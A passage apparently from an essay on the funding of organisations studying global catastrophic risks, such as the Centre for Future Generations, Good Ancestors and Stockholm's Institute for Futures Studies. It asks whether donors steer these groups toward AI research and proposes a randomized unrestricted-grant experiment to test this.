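The Centre for Future Generations is rich by the standards of these groups, with the equivalent of 35 full-time staff. Its chairman and co-founder, Steven Schuurman, is a Dutch software entrepreneur, and the centre thanks its founders for their generosity. It accepts grants from research agencies and public institutions but will not let governments or companies become its main funders. In 2025 its income was only €5.58 million, so it drew

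7.28 − 5.58 = 1.70 million euros

from reserves that its early donors had helped to build up. For 2026 it plans to stay the same size while it looks for more donors.

Good Ancestors has to look abroad for much of its money, because Australia has few large philanthropists and restrictive charity laws. Britain's AI safety institute paid for some of the charity's research, and a programme run by Scott Alexander, a blogger in the San Francisco Bay Area, gave it a grant in 2025. Good Ancestors does not want more than half of its funding to come from one donor. This protects it if one donor leaves, but does less to keep it independent. Three donors who each gave a third would meet that aim even if all three wanted the charity to work on AI, which already takes up about 80 per cent of its effort.

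Sweden has the most local funding. The government founded the Institute for Futures Studies in 1973 as part of the prime minister's office, and it became an independent foundation in 1987. One of its projects, on climate ethics and future generations, received 41 million kronor (more than four million dollars), according to Stockholm University. Szombatfalvy's fortune supports the Global Challenges Foundation, according to the foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. The German research ministry pays for the Heidelberg centre on apocalypses, and the Chinese and Singaporean governments pay for much of the AI safety research in their countries.

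### Closures, new purposes and moves

The best-known closure was in Britain, where Oxford's philosophy faculty closed Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. The university had set it up in 2005 for only three years, according to the *FHI Final Report*. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Bostrom blamed bureaucracy, so the closure was not simply due to donors losing interest.

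Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who had been at Oxford since 2006, went to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. He was already a research associate there during his Oxford years, according to an older Foresight Institute profile, *Senior Fellow Anders Sandberg*. The notes to a podcast interview, unNatural Selection's *Neurotech*, place him at the institute's Mimir Center and list almost the same subjects as before, including unlikely events with enormous consequences.

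The Mimir Center's broad agenda included social collapse, the limits of the planet, the management of outer space, relations between humans and animals, and copies of human minds in computers, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures*. The philosopher Karim Jebari writes in *Karim Jebari* that he "recently led" the project, so it has probably ended. He and Sandberg now appear on the staff list of PRESCIENT, the institute's new centre, which focuses mainly on AI but also studies biotechnology, quantum computing and robotics.

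Other people have moved in both directions. Luke Kemp taught at the Australian National University before he went to Cambridge. Luke Freeman, who used to run Giving What We Can, a charity from the early days of effective altruism in Oxford, joined Good Ancestors. These moves spread knowledge, but they also mean that an organization in Stockholm or Canberra may share more assumptions with British and American groups than its location suggests.

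The Simon Institute narrowed its work to AI governance in 2023 because it considered AI one of the most consequential technologies of the time.

### Whether the money sets the priorities

Critics can argue that the core's funders steer groups without having to give orders. A group with little money applies for the grants that exist, and if most are for AI, it hires people who know about AI. Those people then propose more AI projects, while the group's specialists in food or disease leave and it becomes less able to win grants in those fields.

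The field's priorities can shift even if no group changes its own. Suppose five groups work on AI and five on food and pandemics. If 80 per cent of the AI groups and 40 per cent of the others survive the next few years, four AI groups and two others will remain, and AI's share will have risen from a half to two-thirds. An observer who saw only the six survivors might take their agreement as independent support for the core's ranking of risks.

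However, funders and groups may have learned from the same events. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just appeared, and in spring 2023 many leading scientists publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. A Geneva think tank that put AI first in 2023 could have had good reasons to do so, whoever was funding it. Funders would prefer to support people who had already reached the same conclusion, so groups could have changed their minds before they received the money.

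The work of groups with other funders gives this reply some support. Chinese groups concentrate on AI, and PRESCIENT in Stockholm, whose parent institute has long relied on Swedish funding, calls AI arguably the most urgent of the technologies it studies. PRESCIENT is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because it names Google's DeepMind as a partner and Sandberg spent years in the core. The Centre for Future Generations has kept separate programmes on biotechnology, brain technology and attempts to cool the planet, perhaps partly because its first donors did not restrict it to AI.

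The Global Challenges Foundation, which has its own fortune, has instead moved away from AI in general. It has also drawn American researchers towards its own subjects, so Swedish money can evidently influence what people study, as Californian money can. *Five GCR grants from the Global Challenges Foundation* includes a report on climate change and security by the Council on Strategic Risks in Washington.

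ORCG is the clearest case of dependence on funders, because it said it wanted to continue its other work, on famine and disease, but could not pay for it. The Simon Institute is harder to judge without knowing whether its staff first proposed the narrower focus before or after they discussed money with an AI funder, and whether they had turned down any grants for work on other dangers.

Unrestricted grants would provide a better test. Suppose a funder finds 20 competent groups that work on several catastrophes, then randomly picks ten to receive money for AI only and gives the other ten the same amount to spend as they like. If the second ten also moved most of their staff to AI within a few years, the evidence about AI would probably explain the change. If they kept their food and pandemic programmes while the first ten abandoned theirs, the conditions on the money would explain the difference.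 The experiment would cost little more than the grants.
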